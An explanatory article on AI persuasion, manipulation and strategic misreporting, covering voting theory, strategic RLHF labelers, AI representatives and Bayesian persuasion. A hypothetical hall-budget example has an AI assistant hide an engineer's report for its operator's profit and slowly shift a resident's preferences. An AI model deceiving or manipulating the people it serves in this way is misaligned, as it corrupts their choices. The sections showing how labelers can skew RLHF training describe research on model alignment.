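# Persuasion and Preference Manipulation by AI Systems in Strategic Settings

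## What are persuasion, manipulation and misreporting?

Persuasion is any communication, fair or unfair, by which one party tries to change what another believes, wants or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about where it begins. Misreporting occurs when a person, such as a voter or bidder, gives a decision-maker an answer other than her true preference because she expects a better result from it. All three can occur in one conversation when an AI system advises people, asks them what they want and passes their answers to a decision-maker.

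Governments have begun to treat AI influence and manipulation as a safety question. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI, and its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has a section on the subject. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised its writers. The report notes that hundreds of millions of people now read AI-generated content every day, and it regards much of the resulting influence as benign or even helpful. It raises concerns about criminals using AI to defraud people, political actors spreading extremist views, companion apps fostering dependence, and a slow loss of trust in information. In laboratory studies, AI systems change people's stated beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do, but evidence that AI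 manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory is still limited. Policymakers who act early may therefore entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### Beliefs, preferences and the rules that count them

A belief is a view of what is true, while a preference is a ranking of outcomes. People who agree on every fact can still have different preferences. For example, two friends may both believe that it will rain all afternoon, but one wants to go for a walk anyway and the other wants to go to the cinema. More information about the weather won't settle their disagreement. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes this difference in psychologists' terms, with cognitive states representing what the world is like and conative states what it ought to be like. Preferences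 are also comparative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their standard form as "Agent A prefers X to Y".

The distinction matters because a message can change what somebody does by changing either their beliefs or their preferences. If someone tells the walker that the path has flooded, she will go to the cinema today, though she likes walking as much as ever. If someone persuades her that walking is dull, she will go to the cinema even when the path is dry.

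In a strategic setting, each party's best move depends on what the others know, want and do. In a used car sale, for example, the seller knows the car's faults, the buyer knows how much he would pay, and each decides what to reveal based on how the other might respond.

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision. A show of hands is a mechanism, and so is a sealed-bid auction. Training a chatbot on users' ratings is also one, since the ratings are reports and the chatbot's later behaviour is the decision. Every mechanism is weak in the same way, since it relies on reports that only the person reporting knows to be true or false. The 2007 Nobel Prize press release, which honoured Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for their work on the theory of mechanisms, attributes this problem to information about preferences that is spread among many people, who may use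 it to further their own interests. The Nobel Prize Committee's *Leonid Hurwicz, Eric S. Maskin and Roger B. Myerson* (2007) gives examples such as people who try to cut their own contribution to a joint project and well-insured workers who claim to be sick in order to work less.

Economists call a mechanism strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. This must hold for every person, every combination of true preferences in the group and every false report the person might try, where "gain" means getting a better outcome by that person's true preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies the definition to AI alignment, where people whose preferences influence a model's training may have reason to misstate them. The paper also requires unanimity, meaning that if everyone has exactly the same preferences,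 the mechanism should choose whatever is best by them. Without something like unanimity, strategyproofness is too easy to satisfy. A rule that ignores all reports and always picks the same outcome is strategyproof, because no report can change the result.

Tailoring (also called personalisation) means fitting a message to what the sender knows about one person. Tailored messages can be true, as when a doctor who wants two patients to stop smoking talks to the runner about her lungs and to the new father about his baby.

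### Nine residents and one assistant

Suppose nine residents must choose a single level of spending on their shared hall, from 0 to 100. Their ideal levels are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and each resident is happier the closer the chosen level is to their own ideal. Resident 40 is the one whose ideal is 40, and the others are named the same way.

An AI assistant briefs each resident, answers questions about the hall and collects the nine answers. Residents do not see what the assistant told their neighbours. A rule then turns the answers into a level. The choice of rule matters a great deal, but suppose for now that it is the plain average, which gives 50 if everyone answers truthfully. Suppose also that whoever runs the assistant would profit from a higher level.

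Residents can gain by misreporting their preferences even without the assistant. Resident 70 finds 50 too low, so she answers 100 instead of 70, which raises the average to 53.3, closer to what she wants. Resident 30 can exaggerate too, by answering 0, which brings the average back to 50. Neither is then better off than if both had been honest. Whether this happens depends on the rule. Averaging rewards exaggeration, so it is not strategyproof.

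Selective briefing is a different problem. Resident 40 settled on 40 because she believes that the hall's roof will last another ten years. The assistant has two engineers' reports, both honest. One engineer found the roof sound, and the other found a leak that will need expensive work within two years. The assistant shows her only the report about the leak. She raises her figure to 60 and reports it truthfully, which moves the average to 52.2. In economics, the assistant is called the sender, the party that chooses a message, and Resident 40 is the receiver, who reads it and acts. She still wants a dry building at a modest price, but true statements have changed her belief about the roof. We can judge the damage by comparing her new figure with the level she would choose if she had read everything the assistant could have shown her. If she saw the missing report, she might well move back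 towards 40.

In another case, the assistant says nothing about the roof. Over some weeks of friendly conversation, it keeps talking about how a handsome hall reflects on a community and how proud people elsewhere are of theirs. Resident 40 comes to care about having a handsome hall. Her ideal level is now 60, she answers 60, and the average is again 52.2. This is a preference shift, which is a change in what a person wants caused by the system meant to inform or consult her.

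The arithmetic is the same as in the selective briefing, but the earlier remedies do not work here. Resident 40 would still want 60 if she had both engineers' reports and every other fact about the hall. A strategyproof rule would not help either, because it guarantees only that no one gains by lying, and she is already honest. An auditor would find that all nine answers match what the residents want. Resident 70's false answer can be compared with a true preference, and a choice made without the withheld report can be compared with an informed one. After a preference shift, the only mismatch is between what Resident 40 wants this month and what she wanted last month, and it is far from obvious which the community should count.

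For that reason, Franklin and colleagues think it is futile to build AI to satisfy human preferences without acknowledging that AI can change them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours closer personalisation but also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become the user's wishes after prolonged interaction.

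Even if the assistant changed Resident 40's preferences, that alone is not evidence of wrongdoing, and much depends on how the change came about. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people mostly do not have finished preferences, but form them partly while being asked. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate, and they express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose, rate or set a price. If Kanwal and Tran are right, no wording is neutral, and the assistant affects the result merely by asking "how much should we invest in the hall?" rather than "how much extra tax would you pay for it?" Also, many preference shifts are welcome. Kanwal and Tran cite schools that try to teach children to value fairness and public health campaigns that try to make people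 want to stop smoking. Franklin and colleagues accordingly distinguish between preference change, *permissible* preference change and preference manipulation.

Real conversations will rarely be as clear-cut as these cases. One message about a leaking roof and a proud community can change both a belief and a preference, and even Resident 40 may be unable to tell which change swayed her.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

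The usual distinction is between rational persuasion and manipulation. A rational persuader offers honest reasons that the listener can examine and reject, and if she changes her mind, it is because she finds them good. A manipulator changes the listener's mind without her full awareness or understanding, or by wearing down her judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for the honest kind. Using the word for both is more convenient in experiments, because a measured change of opinion does not by itself show which kind produced it.

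*The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, substantially revised in March 2026), gives everyday examples of manipulation in which Irving has failed to convince Tonya by argument. He might exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, make her feel guilty, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. None of these tactics involves force. The entry cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who contrasted manipulation with coercion. On his view, a coercer restricts what someone can choose, whereas a manipulator leaves her choices open but corrupts how she makes up her mind and comes to want things.

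In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) argues that distinguishing manipulation from other forms of power is both important and difficult. Rival accounts define manipulation mainly as hidden influence, trickery or pressure, and some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. The difficulty arises even in the roof example. Everything the assistant told Resident 40 was true, and a true report is a good reason to spend more, but the assistant influenced the resident by choosing which truth to show.

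*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a version of this in which the speaker means well. The speaker believes that her conclusion is true and justified, but she deliberately leaves out a true fact because she fears that her listener might take it as important evidence against the conclusion and be misled. For example, a doctor who is sure that a treatment is right might not mention a rare side effect that tends to frighten people. Reasonable people disagree about whether this is acceptable. The assistant in the hall example has a weaker defense, because it left out the report about the sound roof for the sake of its operator's profit, whether or not anyone believed that 60 was the right level.

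A ban on changing people's minds would be a poor answer, because people are often mistaken. Suppose Resident 40 had wrongly believed that the community replaced the roof last year. An assistant that showed her both engineers' reports might also move her from 40 to 60, and the average to 52.2, but the decision would rest on better information than before. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, an effect that was still there two months later. They class this as arguably beneficial persuasion. Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell the correction from the selective briefing or the preference shift.

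A human canvasser with enough time could do everything the assistant does in the hall. A language model (software trained on large amounts of text to write replies) adds low cost, a private conversation with each person, and a message fitted to each. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Experiments disagree on whether fitting messages to each person makes them more convincing. Simon also thinks the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention, which is a fair reason for calm about political chatbots that voters can ignore. This is less reassuring in the hall, where every resident has to go through the assistant to be heard.

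## When does it pay to misreport preferences to an AI system?

Misreporting helps when the rule that combines people's answers lets a false answer shift the result further in a person's favor than a true one would, as the plain average did in the hall. If Resident 60 answers 100, the average of the nine answers rises from 50 to 54.4, which is closer to what she wants.

Now suppose the community uses the median, the middle of the nine answers when they are sorted by size. Honest answers again give 50. If Resident 60 answers 100, four answers are still below 50 and four above it, so the median stays at 50. No other lie helps her either. Any answer of 50 or more gives 50, and any lower answer reduces the result, to as low as 40.

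In both cases, the other eight answers determine the range of results Resident 60 can bring about. Under the median, the range is 40 to 50, and she gets the best point in it by answering honestly. Under the average, it runs from 43.3, if she answers 0, to 54.4, but she gets only 50 if she is honest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a general version of this point, adapted from a 1990 result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each person always gets her favourite result from a menu that depends only on what the others reported.

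Under averaging, opposite exaggerations can cancel, as those of Residents 70 and 30 did. If everyone who wants less than 50 answers 0 and everyone who wants more answers 100, the community still gets 50 but learns almost nothing about what people want. When only some residents exaggerate, the exaggerations do not cancel. If Residents 70, 80 and 90 answer 100 and everyone else is honest, the average is 56.7. Averaging therefore favours residents who know to exaggerate over those who answer honestly.

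### Rankings and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Often the options are not points on a scale. Suppose five voters rank three options under the Borda count, which gives 2 points to each ballot's first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. Ties go to A. Three voters rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins by 7 points to 6. If one of the first three voters instead submits A, C, B, she takes a point from B, and A wins the 6–6 tie.

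| Option | Honest ballots | After one A-voter reports A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

The tie goes to A, so she gets her first choice instead of her second. The two B-voters cannot retaliate, because they already rank B first and A last. The result is hard to call unjust, since three of the five voters sincerely rank A first. But the trick is risky, because if all three A-voters use it, C finishes one point behind A, although nobody ranks C first.

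Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that a cleverer point system cannot remove the temptation to misreport, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that choose a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. It assumes that voters may hold any ranking and that at least three options could each win under some set of ballots. Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter's first choice wins whatever the others report.

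Voting theorists call strategically misreporting one's preferences "manipulation". *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* notes that the term is purely technical. It does not refer to bypassing anyone's reasoning.

Menus also help explain why the theorem holds. Suppose there are two voters, Ann and Ben, three options, and a strategyproof rule under which each option can win. Then an option that both voters rank first must win. If option C wins under some pair of ballots, it must still win when Ann's ballot is replaced with one that ranks C first. Otherwise, an Ann who truly liked C best would gain by submitting the old ballot. The same argument then applies to Ben's ballot, so C wins whenever both voters rank it first.

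Suppose Ann's ballot is A, C, B. It leaves Ben a menu of outcomes he can get by changing his own ballot. The menu must include A, because A wins if he ranks it first too. Suppose it also contained B but not C. If Ben's ranking were C, B, A, he would get B, which is Ann's worst option. Ann could do better by claiming that C was her favourite, because C would then top both ballots and win. A strategyproof rule therefore cannot leave Ben this menu. A slightly longer argument of the same kind rules out a menu of just A and C. The menu must therefore contain either only A, so that Ann's favourite wins, or all three options, so that Ben's favourite wins. Further comparisons show that the same voter decides the outcome whatever the ballots, and the proof extends to larger electorates.

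The theorem does not imply that lying usually helps a voter, or that voters will notice when it does. The A-voter in our example needed a good idea of how the other four would vote.

### Ways round the theorem

Each way around the theorem drops one of its conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to the residents because their preferences are single-peaked, meaning each has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which each person reports only this peak. He found that the strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never pass up a change that everyone would welcome are versions of the median, differing only in the fixed extra ballots that a designer may add. For example, a cautious community could add two permanent ballots at 0. The median of the eleven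 ballots would then be 40, and residents would still have no reason to lie.

This protection fails when preferences have two peaks. Suppose Resident 90 wants a proper renovation but thinks a half-finished job is worse than a cheap patch. If she honestly answers 90, the median is 50, which is the half-finished job. If she answers 0, the median falls to 40, which she may well prefer.

Payments can also remove the incentive to misreport, provided that people value the outcome in money. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person states what the options are worth to her, the option with the highest total wins, and each person pays the loss her participation causes the others. Suppose two residents would rather repair the roof than refit the kitchen, by $30 and $20, and a third prefers the kitchen by $40. The roof wins by $50 to $40. Without the first resident, the kitchen would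 have won by $20, so she pays $20. If she claimed the roof was worth $1,000 to her, the result and her payment would be the same. If the third resident claimed $60, the kitchen would win, but he would pay $50 for something worth $40 to him.

Designers can also use chance, but Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over schemes in which either only one person can affect the outcome or only two fixed options can win. The best-known example, random dictatorship, draws one ballot and follows it. Everyone in the hall would answer honestly, since an answer matters only if it is drawn, but the level might turn out to be 10 or 90.

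### Raters as voters

Developers use a similar vote to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two responses to the same request and a person, called a rater, annotator or labeler, marks the better one. A second model learns from many such comparisons to predict which responses people prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to write responses that the second model scores highly.

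When raters disagree, the training method must include a way to decide whose view prevails. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, Conitzer (2024) asks which people get to give feedback and how to weigh their views when they conflict. He considers this a natural question for social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. In the same year, he and a larger group argued that social choice should guide alignment wherever human feedback is diverse. Also in 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues developed linear social choice, a mathematical framework in which a person's liking for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features.

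RLHF resembles the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a proof by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues that annotators can therefore gain by misreporting. Suppose the five raters with the rankings above compare every pair of three responses, A, B and C, to one request. A response's Borda points are the number of comparisons it wins. The A-rater needs to give only one false answer. Comparing B with C, she marks C although she prefers B, and B loses the point that kept it ahead of A.

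Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, proves a related result for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate scoring model. It shows that a response gains probability in proportion to its Borda score, weighted by how often the original model writes the responses it competes against. The proof assumes that the comparison pairs are drawn from the original model and that raters fit a standard model of choice. Real pipelines often oversample long or controversial responses, so the Borda score usually only approximates what training does.

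### What one strategic labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of raters who lie about their preferences. It assumes *k* labelers, each of whom compares *n* fixed pairs of responses. Each response has *d* known features, and each labeler's preferences are a set of weights on those features. Her reward from a response is the weighted sum of its features. She does not always mark the response with the higher reward. If the rewards are r and s, she marks the first response with probability exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(s)), which is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when r is one higher than s.

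A strategic labeler answers as though she had different preference weights. She cares only about how the trained model will behave, judged by her true weights, while the developer wants the highest average reward across all labelers. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can raise her expected reward by using false weights, whatever data the others supply. It is ε-strategyproof if lying can gain her at most ε. These definitions cover false weights but not flipping individual answers afterwards, since a labeler might also flip an answer to correct a mistake.

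A two-labeler example from the proofs shows how a labeler can gain by lying. Suppose the first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response *a* scores ½ on both features, and response *b* scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. With honest reports, *a* has a total reward of 1 and *b* has ¾, so a method that maximises the total picks *a*, and the first labeler gets ½. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, *a*'s apparent total falls to ½. The method then picks *b*, which gives her ¾ and the second labeler 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to maximise the reward of the worst-off labeler.

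The damage can be much larger, as in this example with round numbers, based on a construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues. Ten labelers care about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. An eleventh cares only about seeing her company mentioned, with a weight of 1. Response *a* is accurate (0.99) and doesn't mention the company. Response *b* is inaccurate (0), mentions the company faintly (0.1), and rhymes (0.995), though no labeler cares about rhyme. The true totals are 0.99 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*. But if the eleventh labeler claims to care about rhyme with a weight of 1, *b*'s apparent total rises to 0.995 and *b* wins. She gains 0.1, and the other ten together lose 0.99. The lie works because the method accepts the claimed strength of a preference without checking it.

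Kleine Buening and colleagues construct this worst case for their proof, with one loud labeler and ten quiet ones. They prove what a strategic labeler could do but do not measure how many labelers try it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic behavior as one of several reasons feedback may mislead, along with inattention, ideology and the way platforms hire raters. A paid rater who does not know the training rule and will never use the product has little reason to misreport preferences, while someone with a political or commercial stake in a widely used chatbot has more.

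### What strategyproofness costs

Developers could remove the incentive to misreport by requiring a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best model's total reward, where *k* is the number of labelers. More data does not raise this limit.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each option becomes a response with its own feature, and each labeler gets a reward of 1 from her favourite, slightly less than 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either always follow one labeler, the dictator, or choose between only two options. If there are nine labelers and the method follows the first, it picks her favourite even when nobody else wants it and her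 second choice is everyone else's first. The total reward is then about 1, when her second choice would have given about 9.

Adding randomness does not fix the method. Suppose each of the nine labelers has a different favourite, and all nine share a second choice they like almost as much. Drawing one labeler's ballot at random always selects someone's favourite, again worth about 1 in total, and never the shared second choice, which is worth almost 9. A lottery could also include votes between two fixed options, but when there are many options, the pair will rarely include the best one.

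### A median for many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues then look for conditions under which a median can discourage misreporting in chatbot training, as it does in the hall example. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's weights separately from her own comparisons, using the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that make her answers most probable. It surrounds each estimate with a region that probably contains the weights she reported. Picking one point from each region and taking the median weight on each feature gives one possible set of median weights. The algorithm scores each candidate model using the set least favourable to that model, then selects the model with the highest score.

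The guarantee depends on the developer being able to raise or lower the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best model for any set of weights then maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each weight matters, and the sign of the median weight is the majority's view. The problem therefore becomes a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and nobody gains by voting against her own preference between two options. If labelers could report their weights directly, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof.

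When labelers submit a limited number of noisy comparisons, an estimate based on them can have the wrong sign by chance, so a labeler may still gain a little by overstating her view. The bound on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound also depends on how well her comparisons cover every way the model might end up behaving. Covering only the best behaviour is enough for the usual guarantees but not for this bound, because a labeler who misreports might steer the model toward any behaviour.

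The bound on lost reward has two parts. The first shrinks as the number of labelers grows, while the second grows in proportion to the number of labelers and shrinks with the square root of the comparisons per labeler. If the developer doubles the number of labelers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, so the total number of comparisons increases eightfold.

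The assumption about features is strong. In the example of brevity and warmth, the only choices are *a*, *b* and mixtures of the two, so the developer cannot add warmth without losing brevity, and the guarantee does not apply. The analysis also treats the median and the average of people's weights as nearly equal when there are many labelers, which is reasonable if views are spread evenly around the middle. But if two thirds of people want 0 and one third want 90, the median is 0 and the average is 30, no matter how many people the developer asks. The median is hard to manipulate by lying partly because it does not depend on how far anyone is from the middle, but this also disadvantages a minority with a lot at stake.

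### Is ordinary RLHF already strategyproof?

*Algorithmic Impact* gives a more optimistic answer: ordinary RLHF, which pools all comparisons without recording who made them, is already strategyproof under certain conditions. The paper shows that if preferences are linear and the training comparisons match the choices the model will face in use, the resulting model has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as a lottery in which a randomly drawn labeler makes each choice between two responses. If honest labelers also always mark the response they prefer, without noise, nobody gains by lying. If each labeler's weight is the same on every question, the result is a random dictatorship.

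This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two papers study different methods. The rhyme-lover defeats a method that estimates how strongly each labeler feels and adds up the strengths. The pooled method counts each comparison as one vote for one response, so she can't gain influence by exaggerating how strongly she feels. Noise brings back some of the incentive to misreport. A labeler who slightly prefers one response would honestly mark it perhaps 60% of the time, but she can gain influence by marking it every time.

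The five-rater example also seems to contradict the optimistic lottery result, because the A-rater gained from a false answer about B and C. The two cases differ in how the model is used after training. The lottery result applies to a model that keeps choosing between responses with the probabilities it learned in training. If that model sometimes has to choose between B and C, the false answer makes those choices worse for the A-rater. If the developer instead has the model always give its top-scoring response, only the identity of that response matters, and she benefits from lying.

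*Algorithmic Impact* proves that random dictatorship can still produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare, typically when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The paper does not find this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where the strategyproof method loses only a limited share of the achievable welfare. However, some of the 2,387 people who rated chatbot responses were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This happened with the strategyproof method, with ordinary RLHF, and even with the model that had the highest total welfare.

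Other researchers try to reward honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes payment rules for feedback, including versions of VCG and peer prediction. Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it needs no correct answer to check against. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies workers who rate repeatedly, and calls a method truthful if honest workers gain more influence or pay over the whole period than they would by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues object to an earlier scheme of this type because it assumes labelers want to sway the estimated scores, whereas real people care about what the finished model does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*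 recommends rules that are harder to exploit than Borda-like averaging, and questions that let raters say more than which of two responses is better. These measures may make lying harder or less rewarding, but by themselves they do not remove the limits set by Gibbard's theorem.

### When an AI representative answers for a person

So far people have answered for themselves, but an AI representative learns a person's views, then reports them, votes based on them or argues for them while the person is away. It differs from an AI mediator, which drafts a group's shared statement from what people write themselves.

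A representative makes lying easier, because software can learn the other ballots and do the arithmetic that the A-voter needed. A representative also makes it less clear what counts as a faithful report. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, under which a representative should bring about the same collective outcome that the person would have reached herself. If the A-voter would have lied, a representative that submits her honest ranking fails this test. This problem does not arise under a strategyproof rule, because no voter can get a better outcome by lying.

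Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps a text file of what it learns. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements agents have proposed, and may add one of its own. The site applies the Schulze method, which compares each pair of statements by counting how many rankings favour each one, and can name a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Users can edit everything, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

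The Schulze method picks one winner from ranked ballots, so Gibbard's theorem applies to it. The agents can also read all the opinions in a deliberation, which is much of what a strategic voter needs. Low and colleagues did not test whether agents misreport rankings to win. They were concerned that an agent might write statements to beat its rivals instead of representing its user, so they compared the site's method with nine others on ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents, and both ranked the site's method first. But the two models disagreed widely about other methods, and they judged each statement against the agent's stored profile and opinion, so they could not have detected whether the agent had misunderstood its user.

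Some evidence points to such misunderstanding. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote on their own from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran on outside systems were no more varied. Low and colleagues suggest that the opinions may reflect the model's own default view. They also caution that diversity is an imperfect sign of faithfulness, because people who actually agree will sound alike.

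A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to lie, but it does not correct for a default that the agents share. Suppose each resident's agent in the hall reports a figure halfway between the resident's preference and the model's default of 70. The nine reports run from 40 to 80, and both the median and the average are 60, whereas accurate reports would put both at 50. The median stopped Resident 60 because she was the only one trying to move the result. Here the default raises six of the nine reports, including the middle one, which sets the median.

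A report of someone's preferences can become less accurate at every step between the person and the vote. The interviewer may ask the wrong questions, and the agent may save the wrong parts of the answers or join a debate it knows too little about. When an agent proposes a new statement, the voting site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents move it, so a ballot can include a position that neither the user nor her agent chose.

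Users could correct all this, but they seldom do. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may not have looked. A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which affects its later opinions, but the site does not apply it to similar deliberations the agent has already joined. The more active an agent has been, the more old opinions its user has to find and fix by hand. When a user edits an opinion, the site cannot tell whether the agent misstated her view or she has changed her mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement. Low and colleagues propose asking her when she makes the edit.

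## How does a strategic sender decide what to tell each person?

The shared default in the last example pulled every report towards 70 without anyone intending it. An assistant whose operator profits from a higher budget has a reason to push reports up, and it can choose what to tell each resident. To choose well, it has to predict how each resident will interpret a message from a source with a stake in the answer. Economists have two standard models of this problem, which differ in what the sender can promise. In cheap talk, messages have no direct effect on payoffs, nobody can check them, and the sender cannot commit to a reporting rule. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for revealing information, and the receiver knows the rule.

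In both models, the receiver's preferences stay fixed. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an action easier, or give them information. He uses the word "persuasion" only for giving information.

### Cheap talk

Suppose a single treasurer sets the hall's budget. The right level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the assistant knows it. The treasurer wants to set the budget at that level, but the assistant wants her to set it 5 points higher, a bias of 1/20 of the scale. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the budget and the level they want.

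If the treasurer believed exact figures, the assistant would add 5 to each of them. She would learn to subtract 5, the assistant would then add 10, and so on. Exact figures therefore cannot stay credible, but rough messages can. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender splits the scale into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth is in.

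With a bias of 5 there can be at most three ranges. They run from 0 to 13.3, from 13.3 to 46.7 and from 46.7 to 100, and the treasurer responds to each with its midpoint, which is 6.7, 30 or 73.3. If the truth is 40, the assistant would like a budget of 45. Reporting "middle" gets 30, which is 15 too low, and reporting "high" gets 73.3, which is about 28 too high. The assistant has no report between the two, so it truthfully reports "middle". For truthful reporting to be best at every boundary, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 20 points. Four ranges would need at least 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 points, and the scale has only 100. With a bias of 25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, and the assistant can tell the treasurer nothing she should believe.

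The assistant gains nothing from this. The treasurer corrects for its bias, so on average the budget is no higher than if the assistant were completely honest. Her decisions are also less accurate, which leaves them both worse off. The assistant would do better if it could commit to reporting the exact figure.

Speaking publicly can sometimes make a sender credible. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the cheap-talk model to several receivers. Suppose the assistant advises two communities about the same repair, and wants one to spend 30 points too much and the other 30 points too little. If it reports to each privately, neither can believe anything it says. If it gives both the same figure publicly, whatever it gains with one community by exaggerating, it loses with the other, so it does best by reporting the exact truth.

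In another family of models, senders can withhold evidence but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. The briefing about the hall's roof fits this description. Leaving out one engineer's report worked because Resident 40 did not know the assistant had two. If she had known, she could have asked herself why she saw only one, and guessed that the other favoured a lower budget.

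### A prosecutor who tells no lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the sender the power to commit. In its example, a judge and a prosecutor agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, such as which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

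If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so a flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor reports every result truthfully, and she convicts 60 of the 100 even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that he designed the test to get convictions.

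No investigation can produce convictions in more than 60% of cases. The judge's belief in guilt after seeing the evidence, averaged over all possible results, must equal the 30% she started with. Since she convicts only when that belief is at least 50%, convicting in more than 60% of cases would push the average above 30%. The prosecutor therefore wants the judge to be certain that every defendant she acquits is innocent. If she still thought some of them might be guilty, he could design the investigation to shift that probability to convictions and get more of them.

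The investigation benefits the prosecutor but not the judge. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the 70 innocent ones, but she would also have got 70 right by acquitting everybody.

Kamenica and Gentzkow generalise this by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 50%, then jumps to 1. A straight line from the origin to the top of that jump has a height of 0.6 at a belief of 30%, which is the most the prosecutor can expect. In general, the sender's best expected payoff is the height, at the receiver's starting belief, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. The sender should reveal nothing if the graph is concave and everything if it is convex. The graph is convex for the assistant advising the treasurer, which is why it would have benefited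 from being able to commit to the exact truth.

### When the promise is unreliable

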